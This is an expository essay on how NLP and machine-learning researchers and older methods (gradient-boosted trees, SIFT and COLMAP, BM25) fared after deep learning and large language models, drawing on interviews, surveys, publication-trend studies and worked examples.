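Interviewees described a cycle that had repeated since the 1980s. After an important paper, researchers "exploit" the new method by applying it to one task after another. This work is fairly easy and likely to succeed, but it has low status. Once the obvious gains run out, researchers "explore" by studying the method's flaws, such as bias or inefficiency, or by looking for something different, until the next breakthrough restarts the cycle.

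In the exploit phase, an established specialist can adapt quickly. An expert on coreference, for example, could put BERT into an existing system and publish the improvement. But this opportunity doesn't last. One interviewee observed that BERT would probably do well on any new task after fine-tuning, and that there was nothing more to say. As the field grew, so did the risk that someone else would publish the same idea first.

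Shared software made switching easier. One interviewee used to spend about 90% of the time reimplementing other people's methods from their papers. Later, researchers could download pretrained models and working code from the company Hugging Face, and new students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months. This also eliminated the advantage of a group that had spent years on its own parser, and it made ideas that did not fit the popular tools comparatively harder to pursue, an effect that Gururaja and colleagues call a "software lottery".

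One interviewee described peers from linguistics departments who left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them. This account is second-hand, and the number of people who left is unknown. The study was unlikely to find them directly, because Gururaja and colleagues required interviewees to have at least three publications, and they acknowledge that most of those they interviewed had succeeded and stayed.

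### GPT-3 and a divided field

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access and tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics. He told Quanta Magazine that it seemed he could now reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and he described the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Potts prepared some logic questions to show colleagues that the model was a party trick, but after several attempts he had to admit that it was more than that.

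Other researchers objected to studying OpenAI's model at all. The company had not published the code and charged for access, so outsiders could not check what the model had learned from. Rogers considered building another benchmark but decided that would amount to testing a company's product for free. Meanwhile, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language could never learn its meaning. They compared it to a clever octopus that intercepts people's messages and imitates them without knowing anything about life on land. Michael wrote a paper-length rebuttal to their argument.

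Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers across the field for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, roughly 5% of those eligible. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and guessed how many others would. The figures are percentages of those who took a side, followed by the average guess.

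| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up established techniques will be enough for practically any important problem | 17 | 47 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark results | 88 | 65 |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82 | 53 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67 | 48 |
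| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 51 | 49 |

Respondents greatly overestimated how common belief in scale was. Half of them (65% of women and 42% of men) thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems.

The statement about scaling was extreme, and someone could reject it and still expect a large model to take over tagging, sentiment analysis and summarisation. The 83% who did not agree with it may therefore overstate the share of the field that failed to foresee ChatGPT. The sample was also unrepresentative, since 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and many had heard of the survey on Twitter. Still, the results suggest that a specialist guided by colleagues' views would have had little reason to abandon a task in mid-2022. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the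 University of Pennsylvania, read the questions at his first ACL conference. He told Quanta Magazine that the people who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence had seemed crazy to him, and that he dismissed them until ChatGPT came out.

### What people did after ChatGPT

EMNLP, another leading NLP conference, met about a week after the release. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI thought the problems many researchers were working on had disappeared in a day, and he heard someone ask whether this would be the last NLP conference. Callison-Burch was better prepared because he had gone through the same shock with GPT-3.

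Nazneen Rajani gave a keynote at that conference. A few days later, her manager at Hugging Face told her that the company had dismissed part of its research team. The remaining researchers, who had largely chosen their own research until then, would work either on pre-training, which builds a base model, or on post-training, which trains that model to follow instructions. Rajani disliked the change, but she became one of the first to assemble data for an open reproduction of ChatGPT, and that work later helped her raise money for her own company.

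Doctoral students had fewer options. According to Dugan, many who had already begun their dissertations had to change topic sharply because applying a language model was the only intellectual work left in the old one. Nobody he knew dropped out, but he saw some students drag their feet and grow cynical, which he called "quiet quitting". One of Mooney's students considered leaving for industry but stayed. Some students formed support groups. Callison-Burch remarked that having tenure helps at such a time. Julie Kallini, who started her doctorate at Stanford in 2023, focused on the fundamentals of machine learning to avoid depending on a passing trend.

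Several established researchers began working on the new models. Beltagy's institute built OLMo, a fully open language model, and released it in 2024. Yejin Choi studied the models' failures, such as in multiplying three- and four-digit numbers, and was surprised by how emotionally some colleagues reacted. By 2025 she was thinking more about other problems, partly because she did not want to be only a critic. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India became interested in adapting models to local culture, since translating an English maths problem about key lime pie into Hindi does not help a reader who has never heard of the dish.

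Samuel Bowman and Michael both moved into AI alignment. Bowman, then at New York University, used to check the results submitted to benchmark leaderboards. He noticed that more and more of the best entries were old or simple ideas applied at a larger scale, and began to ask what would happen if that continued for a few years. By April 2025 he was at Anthropic, and Michael headed a laboratory for safety, evaluations and alignment at the data company Scale AI. Michael said that NLP would become irrelevant if it did not adapt, and that to some extent this had already happened.

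These accounts show what was possible for people with good positions or good timing. Journalists picked the 19 interviewees, and most had prominent jobs by 2025, so the fact that hardly any of them had left research is weak evidence about how other researchers fared.

### What became of the old tasks

The change shows in conference papers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) found that 35% of main-conference papers mentioned language models at ACL in 2020, and 84% at EMNLP in 2023. Some of those mentions may be passing remarks, but *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge papers by their titles and abstracts, and still classed more than 60% of those at the main NLP conferences in 2024 as related to large language models.

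Khanbayov and Kurban tracked topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. At ACL, four older tasks levelled off or declined: coreference resolution, discourse parsing (working out how the parts of a text relate), grammatical error correction, and word sense disambiguation (deciding which kind of "bank" a sentence is about). Entity recognition stayed low. ACL published 1,651 main-track papers in 2022 and 4,547 in 2025, so a topic with the same number of papers in both years fell by nearly two thirds as a share of the total.

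These counts rely on keywords and, as with translation, may miss older tasks in papers labelled as language-model research. In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by extracting only each paper's contribution from its abstract and grouping similar contributions. They found that parsing fell from 5.1% of EMNLP papers in 2020 to 0.1% in 2025. About 70% of that decline had happened by 2022, when the share was 1.6%. Researchers wrote the 2022 papers before ChatGPT existed, so most of the decline came before it, in the years of BERT and GPT-3.

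Research on the older tasks declined even for African languages, which have little text for models to learn from. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) counts 25 papers on part-of-speech tagging in 2020 and 8 in 2024, while papers on entity recognition fell from 18 to 5 in a single year. Papers on text generation rose from 14 in 2022 to 40 in 2024. The numbers are small, and a fall in papers does not mean that anyone had solved the task for those languages.

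Khanbayov and Kurban devised a test to predict which research topics would grow. It flags a topic if it is recent, fast-growing, present at three or more of the conferences and still fairly small. They fixed its thresholds on data up to 2021 and applied it to 223 topics as of 2022. It flagged 71, of which 19 at least tripled by 2025, and it missed 11 others that did. Flagged topics were about twice as likely to triple as topics picked at random, but nearly three in four did not. The test looks only for rising topics, so it would not have told a parsing expert that parsing was about to collapse.

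Counts from NLP conferences leave out work published elsewhere, and *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that NLP researchers have moved part of their publishing to general machine learning venues.

### Those who say that language is not solved

Some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed spoke of "solving NLP", and one said that classification had stopped being a problem in 2020. When the interviewers asked what that meant, most became more careful and said that people could solve a dataset, but rarely or never the problem behind it.

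Rogers, now editor-in-chief of the field's shared reviewing system, told Quanta Magazine that she was not worried about NLP because she did not think language was done. She also denied that large language models were a paradigm shift. Since the word vectors of 2013, she argued, researchers had been trying to learn something from a lot of text in the hope that it would help with another task, and only the architectures and their popularity had changed. The history of sentiment classification largely supports her, since word vectors, BERT and GPT-3 each moved more of the learning into unlabelled text. Potts, who judged a paradigm shift by whether people stop asking questions they once thought important, felt that one had happened.

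Bender disagreed more fundamentally, calling the shift to chatbots as all-purpose solutions a dead end. General models now beat dedicated ones in translation contests, which counts against her claim as a prediction about performance. But much of her case is about the field's purpose. *ACL Is Not an AI Conference* (Bender, 2024), her presidential address to the Association for Computational Linguistics, listed questions that belong to NLP whether or not anyone builds a thinking machine, such as how languages differ and which techniques suit which task. She complained that reviewers dismissed papers for not using large language models or for studying one language in detail, but gave no count of such reviews. She also listed eight papers from that year's conference, four of them from the student workshop, that had nothing to do with "AI". One was on speech recognition for Mvskoke, a Native American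 language.

A computational linguist replied in ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?* that stronger boundaries between linguistics, NLP and machine learning would make all three poorer. However, many researchers share Bender's view on the aims of research. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers from NLP, machine learning, linguistics and related fields. Only 29% regarded current NLP systems as intelligent, and 16.2% saw developing intelligent systems as a research goal.

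Opitz and colleagues make a more practical case for linguistics. They concede that it is no longer central to building language systems, but argue that the field still relies on it for choosing and labelling data, for evaluation, for languages with little text, for explaining what models do, and for studying language itself. In one experiment they cite, professional translators ranked translation systems correctly and crowd workers did not. In another, language models relied on a linguist's grammar to translate a language, and the largest models of the time did considerably worse than a human linguist who had read the same book. Ordinary taggers and parsers also remain in use because they can process huge collections of text with little computing power.

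The translation result will probably hold up longer than the grammar-book result, which depends on how good models were at the time. Most of the examples also involve tasks that support a model, such as testing it or preparing its data. They are good evidence that linguistic knowledge is useful, but little evidence of how many people can make a living from it.

In July 2026 Philip Resnik told the ACL conference that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe". According to Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, Resnik believes that earlier fashions in computational linguistics corrected themselves, but that this one may not, because it requires enormous resources and concentrates power in a few hands. Mark Liberman, who reported the talk, was less worried. He recalled an essay in which he and Kenneth Church observed that research communities in the field have shrunk almost to extinction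 before and then grown again. Parsing now accounts for 0.1% of EMNLP papers, few enough to test whether such a recovery can happen again.

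## Where handcrafted methods held out: tables, 3D geometry and text search

Ten years after AlexNet, a specialist in decision trees could still beat the best neural networks on ordinary tabular data. People who reconstructed buildings from photographs still relied on SIFT, and search engineers still had trouble improving on a word-counting formula from the 1990s. While phrase tables and parsers were disappearing from research, specialists in these three areas could keep using what they knew, and some had good experimental evidence for doing so.

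### Gradient-boosted trees

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column holds a different kind of fact about it. The usual task is to predict one column from the others. A decision tree does this with a series of yes-or-no questions ("is the income above 30,000?") whose answers lead to a number. Gradient boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

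Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe a widely used version. For every row, the program calculates *g*, the slope of the error at the current prediction, and *h*, its curvature. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and truth, *g* is simply the prediction minus the truth, and *h* is 1. Write *G* and *H* for the totals of *g* and *h* over the rows in a leaf. The best correction for that leaf is −*G* / (*H* + *λ*), and the benefit of splitting it into a left and a right part is

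½ [ *G*_L² / (*H*_L + *λ*) + *G*_R² / (*H*_R + *λ*) − *G*² / (*H* + *λ*) ] − *γ*

Here *λ* shrinks corrections that rest on only a few rows, and *γ* is a charge for each extra leaf.

Suppose that four flats of 30, 40, 70 and 80 square metres rent for 6, 8, 14 and 16 hundred euros. The program first predicts the average, 11, for all of them, so the values of *g* are 5, 3, −3 and −5. With *λ* = 1 and *γ* = 0, a split between 40 and 70 square metres scores 21.3, and either of the other splits scores 9.4. The program uses the split with the highest score, which gives corrections of −2.67 for the small flats and +2.67 for the large ones. To avoid overcorrecting, it adds only a fraction of each, say 0.3, so the predictions become 10.2 and 11.8. The next tree starts from the remaining errors.

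A decision tree compares one column with one threshold at a time, so it makes no difference whether a column contains incomes or their logarithms. The tree rarely splits on a useless column, and its predictions can jump from one value to another.

Chen and Guestrin found that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published by the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost and 11 used deep networks, with some using both. The two researchers add that feature engineering played an important part in these solutions, so understanding the data also helped people win.

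### Three tests of why trees won

Researchers kept proposing neural networks for tables and reporting that they matched or beat tree-based methods, but the results often failed to hold on new datasets. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared the two more fairly. They chose 45 datasets with columns of different kinds, excluding any that a simple linear model could handle almost as well as a more complex one, and cut the larger training sets to 10,000 rows. They tried about 400 combinations of settings per dataset for each of three tree methods and four neural networks. The tree methods were ahead at every level of tuning and usually trained faster.

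To find out why, the team first smoothed the answers in the training set so that similar rows had similar answers. The trees became much less accurate, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that real tables contain abrupt changes that the trees had learned and the networks had missed.

Next, they varied the number of uninformative columns. A boosted-tree model lost little accuracy when they removed up to half of the columns, which means many of the removed columns had contributed almost nothing. Removing them narrowed the accuracy gap between trees and the simpler networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

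One test rotated the data, replacing the original columns with mixtures of them. Age and weight, for example, might become 0.8 × age + 0.6 × weight and 0.8 × weight − 0.6 × age. The new columns contain the same information, but a tree can no longer split the data by age alone. After random rotations, the networks beat the trees. One type of network, the ResNet, did equally well with or without rotation, so it had gained nothing from having the original columns. It had to learn which mixtures of columns mattered, and that takes more examples when many columns are useless.

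These tests covered only classification with numerical columns, and the benchmark excluded missing values. Within those limits, they gave a tree specialist sound reasons to stay with trees in 2022. But Grinsztajn and colleagues presented the three weaknesses as problems a better network would have to overcome.

### TabPFN and its successors

Neural networks had another disadvantage with tables. A network trained on ImageNet learns about edges and textures that also appear in other photographs, but the columns of a drug database have nothing to do with those of a bank's records. Most tables are also small. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) addressed these problems by generating synthetic training data.

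Their program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it, and uses some of the results as a table's columns and another as the answer to predict. They generated about 100 million such tables and trained a transformer, TabPFN, to fill in hidden answers. Given all the labelled rows of a real table along with the new ones, TabPFN predicts the missing answers in one pass, without any change to its weights.

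The artificial tables included missing values, columns unrelated to the answer, and relationships produced by decision trees and step functions. TabPFN was therefore trained on difficulties that earlier networks had handled badly. The researchers still used a great deal of knowledge about tables, but they put it into the training data.

On datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds on classification tasks and outperformed tree methods that had been tuned for four hours. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst 0, it averaged 0.939 with default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program. With tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. It also won on Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark, and useless columns harmed it no more than they harmed its competitors. However, a single prediction from a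 table of 10,000 rows took 0.2 seconds, against 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost, and Hollmann and colleagues expected trees to do better on larger datasets.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053, and found that tree-based methods and neural networks performed similarly. CatBoost, a tree-based method, came first when each method used its single best settings, but ordinary neural networks moved ahead when the researchers averaged several tuned versions of each method. Combining trees and networks worked better than either alone, so the researchers called the contest a "false dichotomy". They thought practitioners preferred trees mostly because deep learning software was worse written and less well maintained.

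Trees have since fallen further behind. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the TabArena leaderboard of October 2026. LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, ranked 25th of 99 entries and XGBoost ranked 36th, even with tuning and averaging. Pretrained models like TabPFN held the top places, though LightGBM still won 62% of its comparisons with other entries.

The standard tests also made the pretrained models look stronger than they were. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a harder collection of 142 datasets, and found that these models were still at a disadvantage with more than 100,000 training rows and with grouped data, where a model must predict for a hospital or country that is absent from its training set. In September 2026 the company Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* that its newest model led BeyondArena overall, but that tuned combinations of ordinary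 neural networks still did best on grouped, time-ordered and large data. Trees were therefore no longer the strongest method even where the pretrained models were weak. Some users may see no difference, though. A study of patient data, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, found that established methods did as well as the pretrained models.

General-purpose language models have been less of a threat when they make the predictions themselves. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence that boosted trees overtake them as the amount of labelled data grows, and cost far less to run. But language models can now do some of the specialist's other work, including designing features for tables, which is still valuable. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, describe a pretrained model from Google that beats tuned combinations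 of older methods. When they had Gemini 3.8 Flash write feature-engineering code for each dataset, the model's rating rose by another 172 points in classification and 337 in predicting quantities. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons.

### Reconstructing a scene from photographs

Researchers largely stopped using SIFT for image classification within about two years of AlexNet, but kept using it for much longer in 3D reconstruction. The best-known program for this is COLMAP, which Johannes Schönberger and Jan-Michael Frahm introduced in 2016. It uses overlapping photographs to work out where each camera was and where the visible points are in space.

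COLMAP computes SIFT descriptors in every photograph and pairs up those that are nearly the same, since they probably describe the same physical point. It discards matches that no single movement of the camera could explain. Starting from two photographs, it locates their shared points by triangulation, then adds the other photographs one at a time. To place a new camera, it repeatedly calculates a position from a few randomly chosen matches and keeps the position that fits the most other matches, a procedure called RANSAC.

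Small errors accumulate along the way, so COLMAP regularly adjusts all the cameras and points together. This step, bundle adjustment, minimises

Σ ‖ *x*ᵢⱼ − *π*(*C*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) ‖²

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the place where point *j* appears in photograph *i*, and *π*(*C*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) is the place where it ought to appear, given the current estimates of camera *C*ᵢ and point *X*ⱼ.

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a point seems to be 10 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the right, the point should appear 1,000 × 0.5 / 10 = 50 pixels right of the image centre. If it actually appears at 53, it could be 3 centimetres further right, or 9.43 metres ahead instead of 10. A second camera one metre to the right would show which is correct, because the point would appear 47 pixels left of its centre in the first case and 53 in the second. Real reconstructions involve thousands of such comparisons at once.

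The function *π* comes from the geometry of lenses and was already exact enough. Nobody had such a formula for recognising dogs, but here the older program could calculate what a network had to learn from examples.

### Networks that guessed the camera's position

Several groups nevertheless trained networks to go directly from one photograph of a known place to the position and direction of the camera. Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, explain why this worked badly. The last layer of such a network computes

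position = *b* + Σⱼ *α*ⱼ *c*ⱼ

The network learns the vectors *c*ⱼ and the starting point *b* during training, and computes only the weights *α*ⱼ for each new photograph. If all the training photographs come from cameras along a straight line, the network can fit them perfectly with a starting point on that line and vectors that point along it. It would then place every new camera on the line, whatever the weights.

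Sattler and colleagues tested this on an escalator. They took training photographs on the way up and test photographs on the way down in the neighbouring lane, still facing upwards. Two leading networks placed the test cameras roughly on the upward path. A program that matched a variant of SIFT and then calculated the position did well. The researchers had deliberately kept the training data scarce and accept that a network could in principle learn the task from enough photographs. But they also found that no published network of this kind consistently beat a much cruder handcrafted method, which finds the most similar known photograph and reports its camera's position.

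Hybrid methods did better. Some used a network to predict which 3D point each part of the image showed, then calculated the camera's position with the usual geometry. *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression* (2021) describes these as very accurate in small scenes but unable to learn larger ones.

Researchers also used COLMAP to prepare data for newer neural methods. Neural radiance fields, introduced in 2020, are networks trained to produce views of a scene from new angles. For real photographs, researchers usually took the camera positions from COLMAP. Gaussian splatting, introduced in 2023, represents the scene as millions of soft coloured blobs and normally places the first ones at the points COLMAP has found. People who knew how to get a good reconstruction from difficult photographs were therefore useful to those working with the new methods.

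### DUSt3R and VGGT

The more serious challenge came from networks that learn geometry in general instead of memorising one place. DUSt3R, released at the end of 2023, takes two photographs and predicts a 3D position for every pixel, without any information about the cameras. *VGGT* (2025) does this for many photographs in a single pass. According to *VGGT-DP* (2025), VGGT outputs the camera positions, a depth for every pixel, a map of 3D points, and the tracks of points from one image to the next. This covers most of what COLMAP does, and usually takes seconds.

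VGGT learned from large collections of scenes photographed from many angles. One of those collections, Co3D, got its camera positions from COLMAP. Speech researchers had similarly trained neural recognisers on labels from Gaussian mixtures. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) uses VGGT's trained weights as the basis of a robot controller.

Older geometric methods still have two roles. Bundle adjustment can refine VGGT's first estimate, and careful matching suits surveys that need precision more than speed. VGGT is also hard to use on large image collections because its attention compares every image with every other, which takes a lot of memory. Knowledge of SIFT looks less likely to stay useful, since learned matching can supply the correspondences that bundle adjustment needs.

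### BM25 and the rare word

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Stephen Robertson and colleagues in London developed it in the early 1990s, and one common form is

score = Σ IDF(*w*) × *f* (*k* + 1) / ( *f* + *k* (1 − *b* + *b* *L*/*A*) )

IDF(*w*) = ln( 1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5) )

The sum covers the words *w* in the query. Each word occurs *f* times in the document and appears in *n* of the *N* documents. *L* is the document's length, and *A* is the average document length. The settings *k* and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75.

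Suppose someone searches 1,000 documents for "jaguar speed". If "jaguar" occurs in 9 of them and "speed" in 99, their IDF values are 4.66 and 2.31, so the rarer word counts for about twice as much.

| Document | "jaguar" | "speed" | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | average | 8.7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | twice the average | 6.6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | average | 4.5 |
| D ("the big cat can run at 80 km/h") | 0 | 0 | short | 0 |

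Document C cannot rank first by repeating "speed", because each repetition adds less to its score than the one before. Document D answers the question but scores zero, a weakness that neural search is meant to correct. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into vectors, then finds the document vectors closest to the query's.

Dense retrievers did well on questions like those in their training data. *BEIR* (2021) tested 10 retrieval systems, including dense retrievers, on 18 datasets of unfamiliar material without further training. BM25 was a robust baseline, and the dense retrievers often did worse. The best average results came from slower neural methods, including rerankers, which process the query together with each document found by a first search, in this case BM25. Search specialists therefore had reason to learn neural methods, but little reason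 to discard their keyword indexes.

BM25 needs no training examples, and it can match rare names and part numbers that a neural network might miss because it has not learned them. Counting words can also help outside search. In *Beyond IID*, TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, was generally better than a large neural text encoder at converting long passages in tables into inputs for prediction, but the neural encoder was better for short ones.

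### Search by language models

Large language models gave BM25 a new use. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) describes how an agent built on a language model can choose its own queries, read the results and search again. If "jaguar speed" fails, the agent can try "big cat km/h", so BM25's dependence on exact words matters less.

*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.2 and BM25 answered 70.5% of difficult research questions correctly, and that earlier comparisons had underrated BM25 by using poor settings and retrieving too few documents. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 consistently beat dense retrievers built on language models. Dense retrievers had beaten BM25 on another benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, and *SAGE* plausibly suggests that the result depends on the documents used. In BrowseComp-Plus, the dense retriever encoded only the beginning of each document,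 where the answer often was, while BM25 had to index the whole document. *SAGE* used longer documents with the evidence spread through them.

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared BM25 with an agent that looked through files by itself. On the full collection, BM25 found at least one relevant document for 71.6% of questions, compared with 39.0% for the agent, and its overall score was 18 points higher. The agent answered better when it did find a relevant document. Giving it BM25 as a tool raised its scores 7 to 15 points above those of BM25 alone, but it then processed about 101,000 word pieces per question instead of 5,800.

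BM25's advantage does not extend to every kind of search. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a dense retriever was better on average at finding computer code, but BM25 won on 21% to 24% of queries, and the researchers could not predict which ones. When they gave a coding agent different search tools, its success rate at finding the right files changed by only about 0.04, whereas different language models and setups gave rates from 0.03 to 0.30. BM25 has kept its place partly because the choice of search method now matters less, so its survival offers little reassurance to researchers who work on improving search methods.

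### Delay and what specialists did with it

Deep learning came late to tables. Decision-tree methods led until researchers found a way to pretrain a network for tabular data, then lost most of their lead within about two years. Handcrafted methods have held out better in geometry and text search. The laws of projection apply no matter how the matching points are found, and a word index can still search millions of documents with little computation, but these facts protect only part of a specialist's expertise.

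The delay gave specialists more information than vision researchers had in 2012, because they could study what had worked elsewhere. Some went on to build the methods that replaced their own. Léo Grinsztajn, who had shown in 2022 why tree-based models won, was first author of the reports on TabPFN-2.5 in 2025 and TabPFN-3 in 2026. Gaël Varoquaux, a co-author of the 2022 study, helped develop TabICLv2, another pretrained model for tables. Liudmila Prokhorenkova, first author of the CatBoost paper, co-wrote work in 2025 on adapting such models to networks of linked data. Andrea Vedaldi, who had entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with Fisher vectors, co-wrote VGGT.

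These author lists leave out the tree and SIFT specialists who kept working with those methods. Staying may have done little harm to someone applying boosted trees in a bank or hospital, since the software still works and switching to a pretrained model can take an afternoon. A researcher whose papers depended on improving trees had more to lose, and there was little warning in the accuracy tables of 2022. The three tests were a better guide, because each identified a weakness that a network designer could try to fix.

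## What publication records show about who changed direction and who left

Most of the researchers described so far stayed visible enough to give interviews or put their names on well-known software. Publication records also cover people nobody interviewed, but they show only what someone published, where and when. Bao and colleagues used these records to follow 5,359 scientists, who had at least one paper at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, up to 2022. In *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*, published in July 2026, David Jurgens of the University of Michigan followed 4,181 established NLP researchers in a similar way.

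In the machine learning cohort, scientists who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers but received slightly fewer citations per paper. Those who stopped appearing at the conferences had published less than those who continued, but had not kept noticeably closer to their earlier work. Both results depend heavily on the study's measures and choice of cohort.

### Scoring persistence

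Bao and colleagues calculate the persistence score by comparing a scientist's new papers with random samples of the earlier ones. If a scientist published two papers in 2016 and nine before that, the program draws two of the nine, measures how similar they are to the two new ones, and averages the result over 1,000 draws. The average score in the cohort was 41 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 15.

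For impact, they rank each paper's citations against those of the other papers at the same conference that year, from 0 to 100, and average the ranks of everything the scientist published there in that year. Their main equation is

impact = *a*ᵢ + *g*ₜ + *b* × *P* + *c* × *P* × *D* + controls + error

where *P* is the persistence score, and *D* is 0 up to 2012 and 1 from 2013, the first year after AlexNet. Every scientist has a constant *a*ᵢ and every year a constant *g*ₜ. These "fixed effects" absorb whatever stays the same about a scientist, such as lasting differences in ability, and whatever affects everybody in a given year. The equation therefore compares a scientist's more persistent years with the same scientist's less persistent ones. The controls are the scientist's impact in the previous year and the number, standing and familiarity of the coauthors. A second equation predicts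 the number of papers in the same way.

For impact, *b* is −0.002 and *c* is −0.177. For the number of papers, *b* is 0.023 and *c* is 0.005. Suppose a scientist scores 40 in one year after the shift and 50 in another, with everything else equal. For the more persistent year, the equations predict 10 × (−0.002 − 0.177), or about 1.8 percentile points less impact, and 10 × (0.023 + 0.005), or 0.28 more papers. Before 2013, a score ten points higher was associated with 0.23 more papers and practically no difference in impact.

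A loss of 1.8 points would move a paper from the middle of its conference to the 48th percentile. The whole equation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in impact. The estimate is based on 2,739 scientists, about half the cohort, because a scientist needs papers in at least two different years to have a score.

The penalty for persistence took years to appear. Bao and colleagues estimated it for each year relative to 2012. The figures show the difference in impact, in percentile points, for ten points more persistence.

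| Year | Difference in impact |
|---|---|
| 2013 | −0.3 |
| 2014 | +0.5 |
| 2015 | −0.1 |
| 2016 | −1.6 |
| 2017 | −0.4 |
| 2018 | −1.2 |
| 2019 | −1.1 |
| 2020 | −1.7 |
| 2021 | −2.1 |
| 2022 | −2.8 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 or 1.2, so only the 2022 figure differs clearly from zero on its own, but the figures fall fairly steadily. Machine learning scientists who carried on as before seem to have lost nothing measurable in the first three years. By then, nearly every ImageNet contest entrant had changed methods. General machine learning conferences covered many problems besides vision, which may have given researchers who published there more time to change.

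### More papers or better-cited papers

Whether persistence was a mistake depends on whether a scientist wants higher average impact per paper or higher total impact. Bao and colleagues also sorted the years after the shift into bands by persistence score and compared each band with the one for scores of 30 to 40. The last column of the table shows the number of papers multiplied by their average impact, where a paper at the top of its conference counts as 1 and one in the middle counts as 0.5.

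| Persistence | Impact, percentile points | Papers per year | Papers × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | +2.9 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| 20–30 | +1.4 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| 30–40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–60 | −3.0 | +0.54 | +0.22 |
| 70–80 | −6.9 | +1.81 | +0.72 |

By this combined measure, scientists did better throughout in the years when they were more persistent, because the extra papers more than made up for the lower rank of each. A university that counts publications would have rewarded scientists for persisting, while one that looks for a few influential papers might have preferred those who changed direction.

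Most scientists were at neither extreme. About 60% of the yearly scores after 2012 lay between 25 and 50. Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists may have been balancing output against impact, or that the burden of retraining and the caution of funding bodies kept them from moving further. It is also possible that the scientists who moved furthest had the most transferable skills, in which case others would have gained less by following them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

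Some of the link between persistence and output may come from the score itself. Suppose a scientist tosses a coin before each paper to choose between two unrelated topics. The score is 100 when the new and old papers have the same mixture of topics and 0 when they share none. With one new paper and one old one, the average score is 50. With two of each, pooled before the comparison, it is about 73, because a pair often covers both topics. Bao and colleagues always compare equal numbers of new and old papers, but that number is larger in productive years. An alternative measure they built from a list of 30 topics does pool each year's papers. If the main score works the same way, productive years will look more persistent even when the scientist's habits have not changed.

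The figures for outstanding success have a similar problem. Scientists reached the top tenth for yearly impact 752 times after 2012, and only one of those cases involved a persistence score above 75. But yearly impact is an average, so someone with a single paper needs only one success, while someone with six needs nearly all of them to do well. This made the top tenth harder to reach for the most persistent scientists, who were also the most prolific.

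### Does the citation penalty hold up?

Someone who kept working on kernel methods, a leading technique before deep learning, would have a high persistence score and might lose citations simply because fewer people cared about the topic. Bao and colleagues therefore ranked papers only against others on the same topic in the same year. The penalty for ten points of persistence shrank from 1.5 to 1.2 percentile points, so topic popularity explains about a fifth of the penalty. The true share could be larger, because the test divided machine learning into just 30 topics, and a single topic could contain both growing and shrinking lines of work.

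Bao and colleagues also compared scientists with one another. They split those still publishing after 2013 into a more persistent and a less persistent half, then paired 926 scientists from each half who had similar records before the shift. The more persistent scientists published on average 0.84 more papers a year than their matches. Their impact was 0.9 percentile points lower, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34).

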